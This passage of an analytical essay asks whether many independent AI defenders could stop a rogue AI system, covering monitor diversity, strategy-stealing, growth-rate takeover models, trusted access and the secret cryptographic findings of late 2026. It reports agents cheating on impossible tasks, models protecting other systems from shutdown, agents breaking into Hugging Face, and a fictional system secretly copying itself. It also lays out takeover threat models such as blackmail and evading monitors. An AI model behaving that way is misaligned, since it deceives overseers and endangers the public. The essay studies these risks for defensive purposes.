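Using models from different developers may not give the collective approach the independence its defenders need, because the evidence mostly suggests that these models make similar errors of judgement. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between strong models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models. Conduct varies much more. On the same impossible tasks, the two Claude models never cheated and GPT-5.6 Sol always did. A company therefore has good reason to choose monitors from a different developer than the agents they watch, even if both miss some of the same problems. But this precaution may fail too, because models from all six developers showed protective behaviour in the shutdown experiments.

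Buyers can also increase diversity by adding smaller models. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones, the group went from being equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The smaller models were less accurate, and on that dataset the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

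Tieman and Markou choose models that differ by compressing two models' answers together. The more patterns the answers share, the smaller the file. The most different pairs still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. A government could support collective defence with a modest central rule requiring hospitals or power companies to use monitors that pass such a test. Geer and colleagues similarly wanted governments to reduce dependence on Windows through their own purchases and their rules for critical industries.

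Some defenders need not be language models. A fixed rule that stops an agent from opening a payroll database will hold even if every AI monitor misjudges the agent's request. The rule can have its own flaws, but they are unlikely to come from the monitors' training text.

A third reply is that developers can train agents to report wrongdoing. Claude models reported it at high rates without an explicit instruction, although Ozer and colleagues did not test which part of the training produced this behaviour. The cheating colleague also confessed openly, and an agent that hid what it had done would be harder to report. Older Claude models were also among those that protected other systems from shutdown. Still, agents cheated less after reading one honest message, so a model that speaks up may discourage cheating by others as well as expose it.

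On the judging tasks researchers have measured, the strongest models on the market together amount to about two independent defenders, and adding weaker models can raise this to nearly four. Nobody has published a comparable figure for detecting attacks by AI agents. Most organisations probably have fewer independent defenders than the market offers, because they buy from one or two suppliers and would have to pay more people to investigate the extra alarms from additional models.

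## Could a single misaligned system defeat all the defenders?

Even fully independent defenders would lose to an attacker stronger than all of them together. Collective defence assumes that no such attacker will appear. A single misaligned system with a large enough lead would be one, and the defenders might not be able to recover from losing to it.

How large the lead must be depends on the offence-defence balance. Suppose a rogue system controls a share *s* of the world's resources, mainly computing power and money, and defenders need *k* times its resources to stop it. Defenders control everything else, so they can stop it only if

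*k* × *s* ≤ 1 − *s*

This means that *s* can be no more than 1 / (1 + *k*). If defence takes as many resources as attack, defenders can hold out until the system controls half of all resources. If defence takes ten times as many, they fail once the system controls more than about 9%. These limits are optimistic because they assume that everyone else puts all their resources into defence. A system that gets more out of each chip than its opponents could also win with a smaller share.

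### Copying a rogue system's strategy

A rogue system would find it hard to increase its share of influence if everyone else could do whatever it does. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, set out this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each should end up with as much as the AI, and humans keep 99%. The assumption is that, whatever strategy the AI uses, such a group can always find one that gains it about as much influence, which it can later use as it sees fit.

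The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses an extra move never hurts, so the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move, then use that strategy and win. The first player can therefore at least draw in principle, but a real player may still fail to find the right moves. Similarly, defenders with 99% of the resources may have a good strategy available and not use it.

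Christiano lists several ways the assumption could fail. Alignment may be hard, and if people cannot get very capable AI to work for them, they cannot copy a strategy that requires it. People are also fragile. An AI system that doesn't need a living planet can threaten to release a plague, although machines depend on complicated infrastructure that people could threaten in return. Persuasion may work better in one direction than the other, and a single system may coordinate its actions more easily than 99 groups of humans.

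A further exception concerns bargaining. In an invented example, humans and a rogue system each hold half the world's resources, and either can start a war. War has a 40% chance of destroying everything and gives each side a 30% chance of winning it all. Winning everything is worth 100 points to either side, so war is worth 30 points to each. A fifth of the resources is worth only 20 points to the system, which values resources in proportion to their amount, but 70 to humans, who can live well on that share.

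Suppose each side believes the other's threats. If the system demands four-fifths, humans do better to give in, because giving in is worth 70 to them and fighting is worth 30. If humans make the same demand, the system does better to fight, because giving in is worth 20 to it and fighting is worth 30. The strategy therefore fails for humans even though they copy it exactly and have equal resources.

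Defenders would also find it hard to copy a surprise attack. If a hidden system plans a single strike that leaves nobody able to respond, defenders could use the same plan only by striking first, against an opponent they may not know exists.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, raised a different problem in the comments on Christiano's essay. He argued that an AI system that respects its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, which an unaligned system can exploit. For example, the user might not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that the user does not need to understand the strategy. The user could ask the AI to acquire influence and keep the user in control of it, and the AI would judge which resources are useful using all the knowledge available to unaligned systems.

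Dai thought Christiano used a narrow idea of the user's wishes to argue that such an AI was safe, and a much broader one to argue that it could compete. He had a point. An assistant that schedules meetings is easy to check but won't keep up with a rogue system. It might if it gathered money and influence on its own judgement, but then its owner would have to trust it a great deal.

### Guards as capable as the attacker

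Chris van Merwijk's *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* makes this need for trust explicit. Van Merwijk argues that aligned AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the misaligned AI it defends against if it is to protect people indefinitely without itself damaging humanity's future. It may need them at a higher or lower level than the attacker, and may need extra ones, just as police need to be able to track suspects.

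His examples come from human conflicts. Terrorists and the security services who fight them both need to know how to use guns, and both look for weak points in a target. Hackers and security engineers need the same understanding of computers, and many could do each other's jobs. Defenders who must never lose need these skills most, since they have to find the weak points before an attack reveals them. He concludes that "we cannot build weak AI to defend against strong AI".

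Van Merwijk says the thesis is not well argued for and may be too strong. He gives formal verification as an exception, since a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws and a simple program can check the proof. Respirators are another exception, because they work even against a pathogen that the defenders don't understand. So weak defenders can stop a strong attacker if the attack has to pass through something they can seal or prove free of the relevant flaws.

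Nobody knows how to block everything a very capable system might try, and where general protections don't apply, the thesis seems roughly right. If so, an AI that can stop a takeover could probably carry one out. Collective defence then needs several systems near the highest level of ability, all of them trustworthy, so someone must already have largely solved alignment for those systems. Developers can't take that trustworthiness for granted, since more than 90% of the agents studied in the Hugging Face case joined the attack.

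### How 1% could become half

Growth rates matter more than the starting position. Suppose a rogue system begins with 1% of the world's resources. If it grows at the same rate as everyone else, its share stays at 1%, however fast the world changes. If it instead doubles its resources every month while the rest of the world takes two months, the ratio of its resources to everyone else's doubles every two months.

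| Months | Rogue system's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 6 | 7.5% |
| 12 | 39% |
| 18 | 84% |
| 24 | 98% |

The system draws level after about 13 months. In general, if it doubles every *a* months and the rest every *b* months, the time it needs is

log₂(99) / (1/*a* − 1/*b*)

where log₂(99), about 6.6, is the number of times the ratio must double. If the system started with a hundredth of 1% instead, it would still draw level in about 27 months. But if it doubled every 1.8 months instead of every month, it would need about ten years. Defenders therefore gain more from keeping the growth rates close than from making the system start small.

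Defenders may also have less time than the table suggests. If defence takes ten times the resources of attack, they fail when the system passes 9%, which happens in less than seven months.

The numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. By the time the system caught up with everyone else, it would have grown almost 10,000-fold and they would have grown about 100-fold, which is more than chip factories could supply. A system could still grow faster than everyone else if it improved its own software faster than others can, reinvested everything while people spent most of their income on living, or broke into other people's computers, which would add to its share and reduce theirs.

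Many of the same facts could also hold it back. New chips and power stations take years to build, and a system without a legal identity has trouble buying either. If defenders can copy its improvements, its advantage disappears. Defenders can also take resources away from it. In the example, they could hold the system at 1% by finding and shutting down about 29% of it every month. That is hard if the system is hiding, but they don't have to find all of it.

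### Slow takeover and rapid attack

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto Barten and Sammy Martin, 2025) examines whether defensive AI could stop an equally capable takeover-level AI, meaning one that could seize control of the world. It compares a rogue system that gathers resources for years with one that attacks almost immediately.

In the slow case, a company has already deployed the system. The system conceals its aims while becoming part of the economy, and perhaps of government and the armed forces. People come to depend on it, and it gains influence over factories or robots. It attacks only when it can disable human resistance quickly.

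The rapid attack begins in the developer's laboratory, during or shortly after the system's development. At that stage the system may be better than people at hacking but only about as good at long-term planning. It might attack power grids, banks and communications at the same time, or blackmail people into working for it. Its chances could be poor, but a system that expects its developer to replace it may have little to lose by trying. Barten and Martin cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks such a system might rebel at the first opportunity instead of waiting until it was sure to win. It could also overestimate its strength, or pursue some smaller aim without planning to take over, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face to get information about a test.

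A slow takeover and a rapid attack call for different defences. Defenders have time to respond to a slow takeover but may not recognise the danger. A rapid attack is easier to recognise, but the outside world may have only hours to respond, and the developer may be the only one able to prevent it.

Defensive AI has another disadvantage in both cases. Its owners are people or organisations that must obey the law, so it has to obey as well. A rogue system can copy itself onto any server it breaks into and pay people with stolen money. Barten and Martin describe several forms that defensive AI could take:

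- A private security company's AI can protect its clients' servers but has few rights on anyone else's.
- Police AI can act more widely, but only after a crime and within its own country.
- Military AI can operate abroad, though other states may treat its actions as war.
- An intelligence service's AI could act in secret, with the same danger of escalation if another state finds out.

They also consider AI that runs a government. It could use all the state's legal powers, but would itself be an enormous concentration of power.

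The owner's consent matters too. If a company agrees that its own system has gone wrong, others can help to stop it. If the company thinks the system is harmless, or wants it to take over, defenders may have no right to intervene until the system breaks the law. A system that gained control through persuasion and ordinary business might never break the law.

On the other hand, law-abiding defenders have staff, public trust, help from the authorities and money they can spend openly. These advantages could outweigh the freedom to steal. Barten and Martin leave open which side gains more.

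They are more definite about what they call the "single domain theorem". If an attacker can win in one domain, such as biology or hacking, and that victory is enough for a takeover, the defenders lose even if they succeed in every other domain. This is almost true by definition, but it affects how much protection layered defence provides. Within a domain, three independent layers that each stop 90% of attacks together let through only one in a thousand. But each additional domain in which an attacker could win a takeover lowers the defenders' overall odds. With five such domains and a 95% chance of holding each, defenders hold all five only about 77% of the time, again assuming independence.

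Barten and Martin think attackers have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in cybersecurity, though they call these estimates speculative. They still recommend overlapping defences, which they illustrate with a fictional scenario about a logistics system called LogiCore-7. The system passes its safety tests, then quietly copies itself onto other machines and breaks into the control systems of partner warehouses. A separate security agency notices unusual encrypted traffic, and another monitor detects excessive use of computing power. A crisis centre combines the warnings, and its staff isolate LogiCore-7 before it can spread further.

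The story is plausible, but its monitors can see into several companies' networks, and its centre can coordinate a response across all of them. In July 2026 nobody could see across companies in this way, and Hugging Face and OpenAI took days to connect what each knew.

### Steps that defenders may not take in time

The means to stop a rogue system are useless unless someone is willing to use them early enough. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), where AGI means AI that can do most of what people can. He was pessimistic even if careful people had powerful, obedient AI before someone careless let a dangerous system loose. He thought defending the world might require drastic action in advance, and that the careful people would probably not take it because it would be illegal, unpopular or far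 outside what anyone considered normal.

Such action could include breaking into another company's computers to shut down its project, restricting who may own large numbers of chips, or rebuilding power grids so that an intruder cannot use them to harm people. An obedient AI might recommend any of these, but its owners would have to agree. Most companies would rightly refuse the first, since it would also be dangerous for AI developers to attack one another on suspicion. The other two need governments, which seldom spend that much or restrict an industry that severely before a disaster.

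Events in 2026 partly support Byrnes. In June, OpenAI's staff found agents using a message board and let the run continue, although they could have stopped it legally and cheaply. The signatories of the August open letter made no commitments.

Byrnes may have been too pessimistic about warnings. Barten and Martin think early rogue systems could plausibly make rash attempts and fail, which would give defenders evidence of the danger while they can still act. Public incidents have already led OpenAI to improve its monitoring and Hugging Face to change its alerts, but these repairs were far less drastic than the kind Byrnes had doubts about.

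### Will a rogue system face near-equals?

The most important reply to the objection is that AI progress is gradual. A new system appears in a world where many developers, governments and companies already run slightly older ones. By the time a system could defeat the defences of 2026, those defences will be out of date, and defenders will have AI that is almost as good. To get far ahead of all of them, the system would have to make a leap that nobody else could soon match.

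The measured gaps between models are small. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. On cyber tasks, the gap was six to seven months in October. AISI estimated the cyber gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, and Epoch AI has always found the gap to be between four and 14 months.

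Still, a lead of a few months can decide a particular contest. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over AISI's hardest simulated network, but GPT-6 Astra did so in every completed run. The same lag in months also means a larger gap in ability when progress speeds up. Epoch AI measures the four-month gap as 8 points on its index of AI capabilities. Gaining 8 points would take about seven months at the long-run rate Epoch AI calculates, which is 14 points a year since September 2024, so the best models seem to have been improving faster than usual.

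### Faster progress at Anthropic

The gap could widen if one developer's AI speeds up that developer's own research. METR investigated this at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

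The speed-up falls to 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. This could mean that Anthropic is pulling ahead, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two other explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

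It matters for collective defence whether one developer speeds up or both do. Suppose two developers are level and one starts to progress twice as fast. After six months, it will be ahead by six months of progress at the old rate. If both double their pace, they stay level. But if one starts four months behind and stays four months behind, the gap in ability will grow to eight months of progress at the old rate.

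Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation, thinks the process could feed on itself. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that capability depends on both computing power and methods. To double overall progress through methods alone, researchers would have to improve them perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods, or roughly four to nine times.

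Sustaining the new pace takes still more, because the easiest improvements are made first. Cotra's rough estimate for today is therefore ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. If this continues to compound, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Cotra did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence, and her formula is deliberately simple. If computing power for experiments matters more than she assumes, extra labour would help less.

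Her argument shows how gradual progress could still produce a decisive lead. One developer's AI would only have to do more and more of the research while outsiders had no access to that AI or to the methods it found. Developers already keep such methods secret. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This secrecy may be sensible, since some of those developers might be careless, but it also prevents defenders from copying the methods.

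### Models that only their developers can see

Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models, so they understate how far ahead a developer may be. There is no regular public measure of this lead. METR has had some access to unreleased models. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it found that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Cotra judged from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

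In a rapid attack by an unreleased model, how far the model outmatches its own developer's monitoring may matter more than how far it outmatches the public's best tools. The first defenders it would face are a few of the developer's employees and the AI systems they use, which may be copies of the same model. The many defenders outside would help only if the model got past those inside.

### A rogue system's handicaps

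Defenders start with nearly all the resources. They own the chips, the power stations and the bank accounts, and the law is on their side. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* frames this as a challenge: humanity now has all the power, so people would have to make an irreversible mistake before they could lose it. A rogue system has to take what it needs from people who would rather keep it, and who can switch off its machines if they notice.

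But the slow takeover works through this kind of mistake. In the discussion with Dai, Christiano said he was particularly concerned that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. A company can let an AI system manage its money and servers without any fight, and may see nothing to correct until it tries to take them back.

The need to stay hidden is a more practical handicap. A system needs large amounts of computing power to grow, and whoever pays for it may notice. Each new machine or human helper adds another chance of discovery, and investigators can read agents' plans in the message boards and accounts they use to coordinate.

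METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become considerably harder to shut down within months. The companies could withdraw from the exercise without explanation and remove private information, but METR did not need their approval to publish.

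Later events fit that picture. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face made little effort to hide from people, and investigators reconstructed most of what happened from the agents' messages. A system that tried to hide would be harder to find, but it would have to grow more slowly, which would give defenders time. The need to hide therefore helps defenders against a slow takeover, but much less against a rapid attack, which needs secrecy only until it begins.

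Finally, AI systems with different aims may oppose one another. A system whose goal is to control the world threatens every other system's plans as well as people's. A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, an essay that argues against AI doom, argues that a single AI would have to outdo the vast majority of people and other AI systems. The commenter considers this extremely unlikely because specialists tend to be better than generalists at their own work. A rogue system would have to beat the best security AI at security and the best trading AI at trading.

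This is a good argument against one system acting alone, but AI systems could also act together. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AI systems no more capable than people could still win if they came to outnumber people, controlled more resources and coordinated. They would need only a plan that each preferred to human control, even if their ultimate aims differed. Coordination might be easiest for copies of one model, but the models in the shutdown experiments also protected systems made by other developers.

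Even real conflict among AI systems may not protect people. Two rogue systems fighting over the same data centres would slow each other down, but neither would have a reason to keep a nearby hospital supplied with power. People benefit from the conflict only if at least one of the strong systems is working for them.

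## Does collective defence replace central control or depend on it?

Internet defence is less decentralised than the analogy with AI usually suggests. Millions of organisations guard their own systems, but they rely on a few companies and public bodies for services they could not provide alone.

### Central functions inside cybersecurity

Microsoft, Apple and Google send security updates to billions of devices, and most owners install them without knowing what they change. British officials counted on this in December 2026, when a new threat to encryption became public. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that people who use reputable services and devices with automatic updates "will automatically get the uplift" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). About 70% of British internet traffic already had the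 newer encryption, though probably few of its users chose it. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 was also installed automatically.

A few bodies also vouch for the identity of websites. When a browser connects to a bank, it checks a digital certificate signed by an organisation called a certificate authority. The browser accepts the signature only if the authority is on a list of trusted ones, and Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla keep the most important lists. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites, which someone used to spy on people in Iran. The browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

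States have powers that private defenders lack. A security firm can block a criminal's server, but it needs the police to arrest the criminal. Governments also set standards. For example, the American standards agency NIST ran the public competition that produced AES, the cipher that protects most web traffic.

AI defence would probably need versions of all these services. Developers can already update closed models for every customer at once. If AI agents' identities are to be traceable, as the August open letter asked, somebody would have to vouch for the agents and withdraw the certificates of those that misbehave. Websites could then turn away agents without certificates, though a rogue agent might pretend to be a person. Courts could punish people who misuse AI, but when a misaligned system does harm, they can hold only its developer or operator responsible.

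None of these bodies decides who may own a computer, and many of the best tools for testing a network's defences are free to download. Cybersecurity is therefore good evidence that collective defence needs central services, but weaker evidence that an authority must decide who gets the strongest AI.

### How much protection people provide voluntarily

Economists have a way to predict where voluntary defence will fall short. When protection benefits people whether or not they contribute to it, they are tempted to leave the work to others, a problem called free riding. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that the size of the problem depends on how individual efforts combine. Hal Varian applied the idea to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, which distinguishes systems whose safety depends on everyone's total effort, the weakest member's effort or the best member's effort.

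Suppose 100 hospitals share a records network, and a breach would cost each of them $10 million. Each $1 million unit of protection removes about 63% of the remaining risk, so *F* units reduce the chance of a breach to *e*^(−*F*). A hospital that considers only its own losses stops buying protection when the last dollar it spends saves it just one dollar, which happens after 2.3 units, when the chance of a breach is 10%. But a breach would cost the whole group $1 billion, so the group should continue until the chance is 0.1%, which takes 6.9 units. The additional protection would cost $4.6 million and reduce the group's expected losses by $99 million.

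If *F* is the total effort, as when hospitals search shared software for flaws, nobody has a reason to add more once the total reaches 2.3 units, so the chance of a breach stays at 10%.

If *F* is the best single effort, as it is when one hospital writes a patch that the rest can copy, one hospital buys 2.3 units and the others buy nothing. The shortfall is the same in this example but harder to fix, because 99 small separate efforts add nothing to a large one. The hospitals would have to pool their money to fund one team.

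If an intruder can enter through any hospital, *F* is the lowest effort any hospital makes, and all 100 have to buy each unit of protection. A 10% risk is then the best the group can reasonably do. Free riding disappears, because a hospital that expects the others to spend $2.3 million each will want to spend it too. But if one hospital can afford only half a unit, the risk rises to 61% for everyone, and the others gain nothing by spending more than it does. They would be better off giving it the missing $1.8 million, about $18,000 each, if someone organised the collection.

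In the laboratory experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, players who moved in turn behaved much as the theory predicts. They free rode least when the group's result depended on the weakest effort and most when it depended on the best one.

Defence against misuse of AI involves all these cases. Searching public code for flaws depends on total effort. Producing a patch or a machine-checked proof depends on the best effort, and a large company may value one enough to pay for it alone. Keeping dangerous capabilities from criminals depends on the weakest member, since a criminal can choose the developer with the loosest safeguards on a good enough model.

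Protection against misalignment depends even more on the weakest member if any one of several developers could build a system that nobody else can contain. Suppose each developer has an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of such a system. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is nearly 10% with ten developers and 63% with 100. The reassuring result for the hospitals doesn't apply here, because it assumed that they were alike and that none gained from being careless. A developer that skips safety work may get ahead of its competitors, while most of the harm would fall on other people. An enforced minimum standard deals with this problem directly, while more defenders help only if they can contain the failure afterwards.

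This is not an argument for a single developer, whose failure might leave nobody else able to respond.

### Trusted access as a compromise

Trusted access is meant to involve many defenders while keeping some control over the strongest tools. OpenAI began piloting it in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber*, automated monitors look for suspicious activity but can also interrupt honest security work. Researchers and security teams that need a less restricted model can apply to an invitation-only programme. Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026) reported that Anthropic was stricter in April, limiting its Mythos Preview model to a group of companies it had chosen.

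Later that month, OpenAI set out its reasons for a broader scheme in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), which rejects both unrestricted release and confining the best cyber models to a few organisations. It describes access tiers ranging from people checking their own code to organisations that protect many others. Users of more powerful or less restricted models must accept more obligations, such as proving their identity, making legal declarations, meeting basic security standards, reporting abuse and being monitored. OpenAI can later lower a user's quota, move them to a lower tier or cut them off.

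The plan fits the economics fairly well. OpenAI gives priority to companies whose work protects thousands or millions of other users, where one good effort has the most effect. It intends to reach small hospitals, school districts and water utilities through security firms and government programmes, because many could not run such a model themselves. It also wants the government to lead a coordination hub where AI companies and cloud providers can share warnings and act on them quickly.

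The main complaints are about who gets access. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Yet OpenAI was then limiting first access to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers (Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026)). By August, leading models were still frequently refusing many defenders' requests, and OpenAI offered vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)). In September, it announced the broad release of Astra but again limited the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

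OpenAI's plan includes no right of appeal for defenders that OpenAI refuses or removes, and no outside body to check its decisions. A security team that loses its tier can only ask OpenAI to reconsider, whereas a bank that loses its licence can usually go to court. This matters most to security firms that compete with OpenAI's own products.

Other practitioners think money is a bigger obstacle than permission. In CPO Magazine's *"Limited Window" to Harden Cyber Defense Against AI Requires a Collective Effort*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security asks why companies that earn billions from security don't give away threat intelligence and provide free services to towns that can't pay. Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the security firm Xcape, wants public money to cover the basics before AI, such as taking industrial controllers off the public internet and making sure someone is responsible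 for each system. They have a point, since a town gains little from access to the best model if it has nobody to act on the findings.

### Open-weight models as shields and weapons

OpenAI's plan assumes that restrictions on any given capability will lose their effect over time, partly because open-source alternatives improve. By AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind, a criminal who could never pass OpenAI's vetting may need to wait only about half a year for a comparable one, the same wait that honest defenders outside the scheme face.

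An open-weight model appeals to defenders mainly because it makes them independent of suppliers. Hugging Face needed that independence when commercial models refused its requests, and a foreign government can run the model without relying on an American company or American policy. Researchers can also examine the model and adapt it to networks its developer has never seen.

The same freedom helps attackers, who can also remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests. But closing every model would not stop all attackers, since some of the attacks the NCSC reported in November relied on illegally resold access to closed models.

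Timing probably matters more than whether weights are eventually public. A newly released model helps attackers first, because using a flaw is quicker than fixing it. The release should be less dangerous once defenders have fixed most of the flaws the model can find, which suggests giving them a closed version first and publishing the weights some months later. This delay would be reasonable for software flaws, but much less so for a model that can help make a pathogen, because no patch would be ready when the delay ended. The delay also works only if other developers wait, since the weakest-member problem returns if one of them publishes an equally capable model early.

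### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

Both kinds of protection were at work when AI companies found weaknesses in the encryption that the internet uses. Anthropic had published earlier findings openly. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), from July, described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), welcomed the timing because the world was moving to post-quantum cryptography, new methods designed to withstand quantum computers. He hoped that AI attacks would give people real confidence in the methods that survived.

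The later findings were weaknesses in the underlying mathematics of algorithms already in use, and they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) wrote that researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also brought forward the move of their own systems to the post-quantum standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

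The public had first heard of the discoveries on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects American government networks, urged operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their own switch. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed this advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

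The government had also intervened in the research itself. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, was less certain that every company had complied. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let it see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these rules would be binding.

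This was collective defence under partial central control. Separate companies found the weaknesses, and thousands of organisations have to replace the old algorithms, mostly through updates from a few software makers. But a public agency had already set the replacement standards, and the US government helped decide what everyone else would learn.

Secrecy harmed defenders less here than it would have in the PHP case. The owner of a web server could do little until the PHP patch arrived, but post-quantum standards already existed, so an organisation could switch to them without knowing what was wrong with the old methods. An organisation that does not know which algorithms are weak still cannot tell which systems to replace first.

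The secret may not last long enough. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, while the NCSC's timetable gives organisations until the end of 2030 to switch their highest-priority systems. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third could probably do the same. Exploiting them may take far more computing power than most attackers have, and Whitehouse did not expect criminals to manage it. Even so, the pause can only give organisations more time, and its value will depend on how many systems switch before someone else succeeds.

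### What central control costs

A government can do some things that competitors would struggle to arrange among themselves. The government asked three rival companies to stop the same research, so no company had to fear that it alone would fall behind. It also warned its British counterpart through classified channels without telling the public how the attack worked. Altman, who in August had warned against trading liberty for safety, said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds, though he called encryption "a little bit of special case".

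The burden falls partly on defenders. According to Geo News, Anthropic lost nearly two months of work to the pause, just when cryptographers most wanted to test old algorithms. Some foreign cryptographers risked losing access to their own work if the US government classified it. Allies with access to secret channels can prepare early, but other countries must rely on what Washington makes public. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, said "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and expected the proposed rules to fail because foreign companies could do the research anyway.

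American controls on encryption have failed before. In the 1990s the government restricted exports of strong encryption, so software makers shipped versions with weakened encryption abroad. The government later relaxed the rules, but many programs still supported the weak encryption. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using it.

Secret control is also easier to abuse. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks the government handled the encryption findings well. Some of those decisions may have prevented serious harm, but outsiders cannot tell whether the administration acted because a model was dangerous or because its developer was out of favour.

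The NSA has a conflict of interest as well, because it can no longer use a weakness for spying after reporting it. It kept a flaw in Windows secret for years and built an exploit for it called EternalBlue. Someone stole the exploit and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to disrupt Britain's health service and many other victims. An agency that saw every AI discovery first would hold a much larger store of such secrets, and one theft could expose them all.

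Some of these problems come from secrecy and could be reduced. A licensing authority with published rules, independent inspectors and a right of appeal would be harder to abuse than private requests from an intelligence agency. It would still exclude people and could be slow.

### When attacking first pays

Central enforcement is not the only way to keep order among many powerful parties. Countries trade and keep agreements without a world government, and most companies do not sabotage their rivals even when they might get away with it. This kind of order can last as long as no party would gain by attacking first.

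Suppose an attacker gains *G* if nobody discovers the attack in time and loses *L* if somebody does. If the chance of discovery is *q*, the attack does not pay when

*q* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If the gain is 100 and the loss is 300, a 25% chance of discovery is enough to deter a calculating attacker. If the attack would leave the victims barely able to retaliate, so that the loss is only 20, the chance of discovery has to exceed 83%.

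Large conspiracies are usually risky because they need many people. If 50 people take part and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing the plan, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will. Defenders can increase the risk by keeping attackers unsure of what defenders can detect. Strong defences also reduce what an attacker can gain and give peaceful parties less reason to strike first out of fear.

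Advanced AI could weaken each of these restraints. A government or company that can use AI agents instead of soldiers and engineers needs far fewer people who might object. The agents may not replace those people as whistleblowers, since none of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in alerted a human. A very capable system might also build factories or weapons where its rivals could not see them, or strike so hard that nobody could respond. In the formula, *L* would then fall towards zero, and even the highest realistic chance of discovery would not deter the attack.

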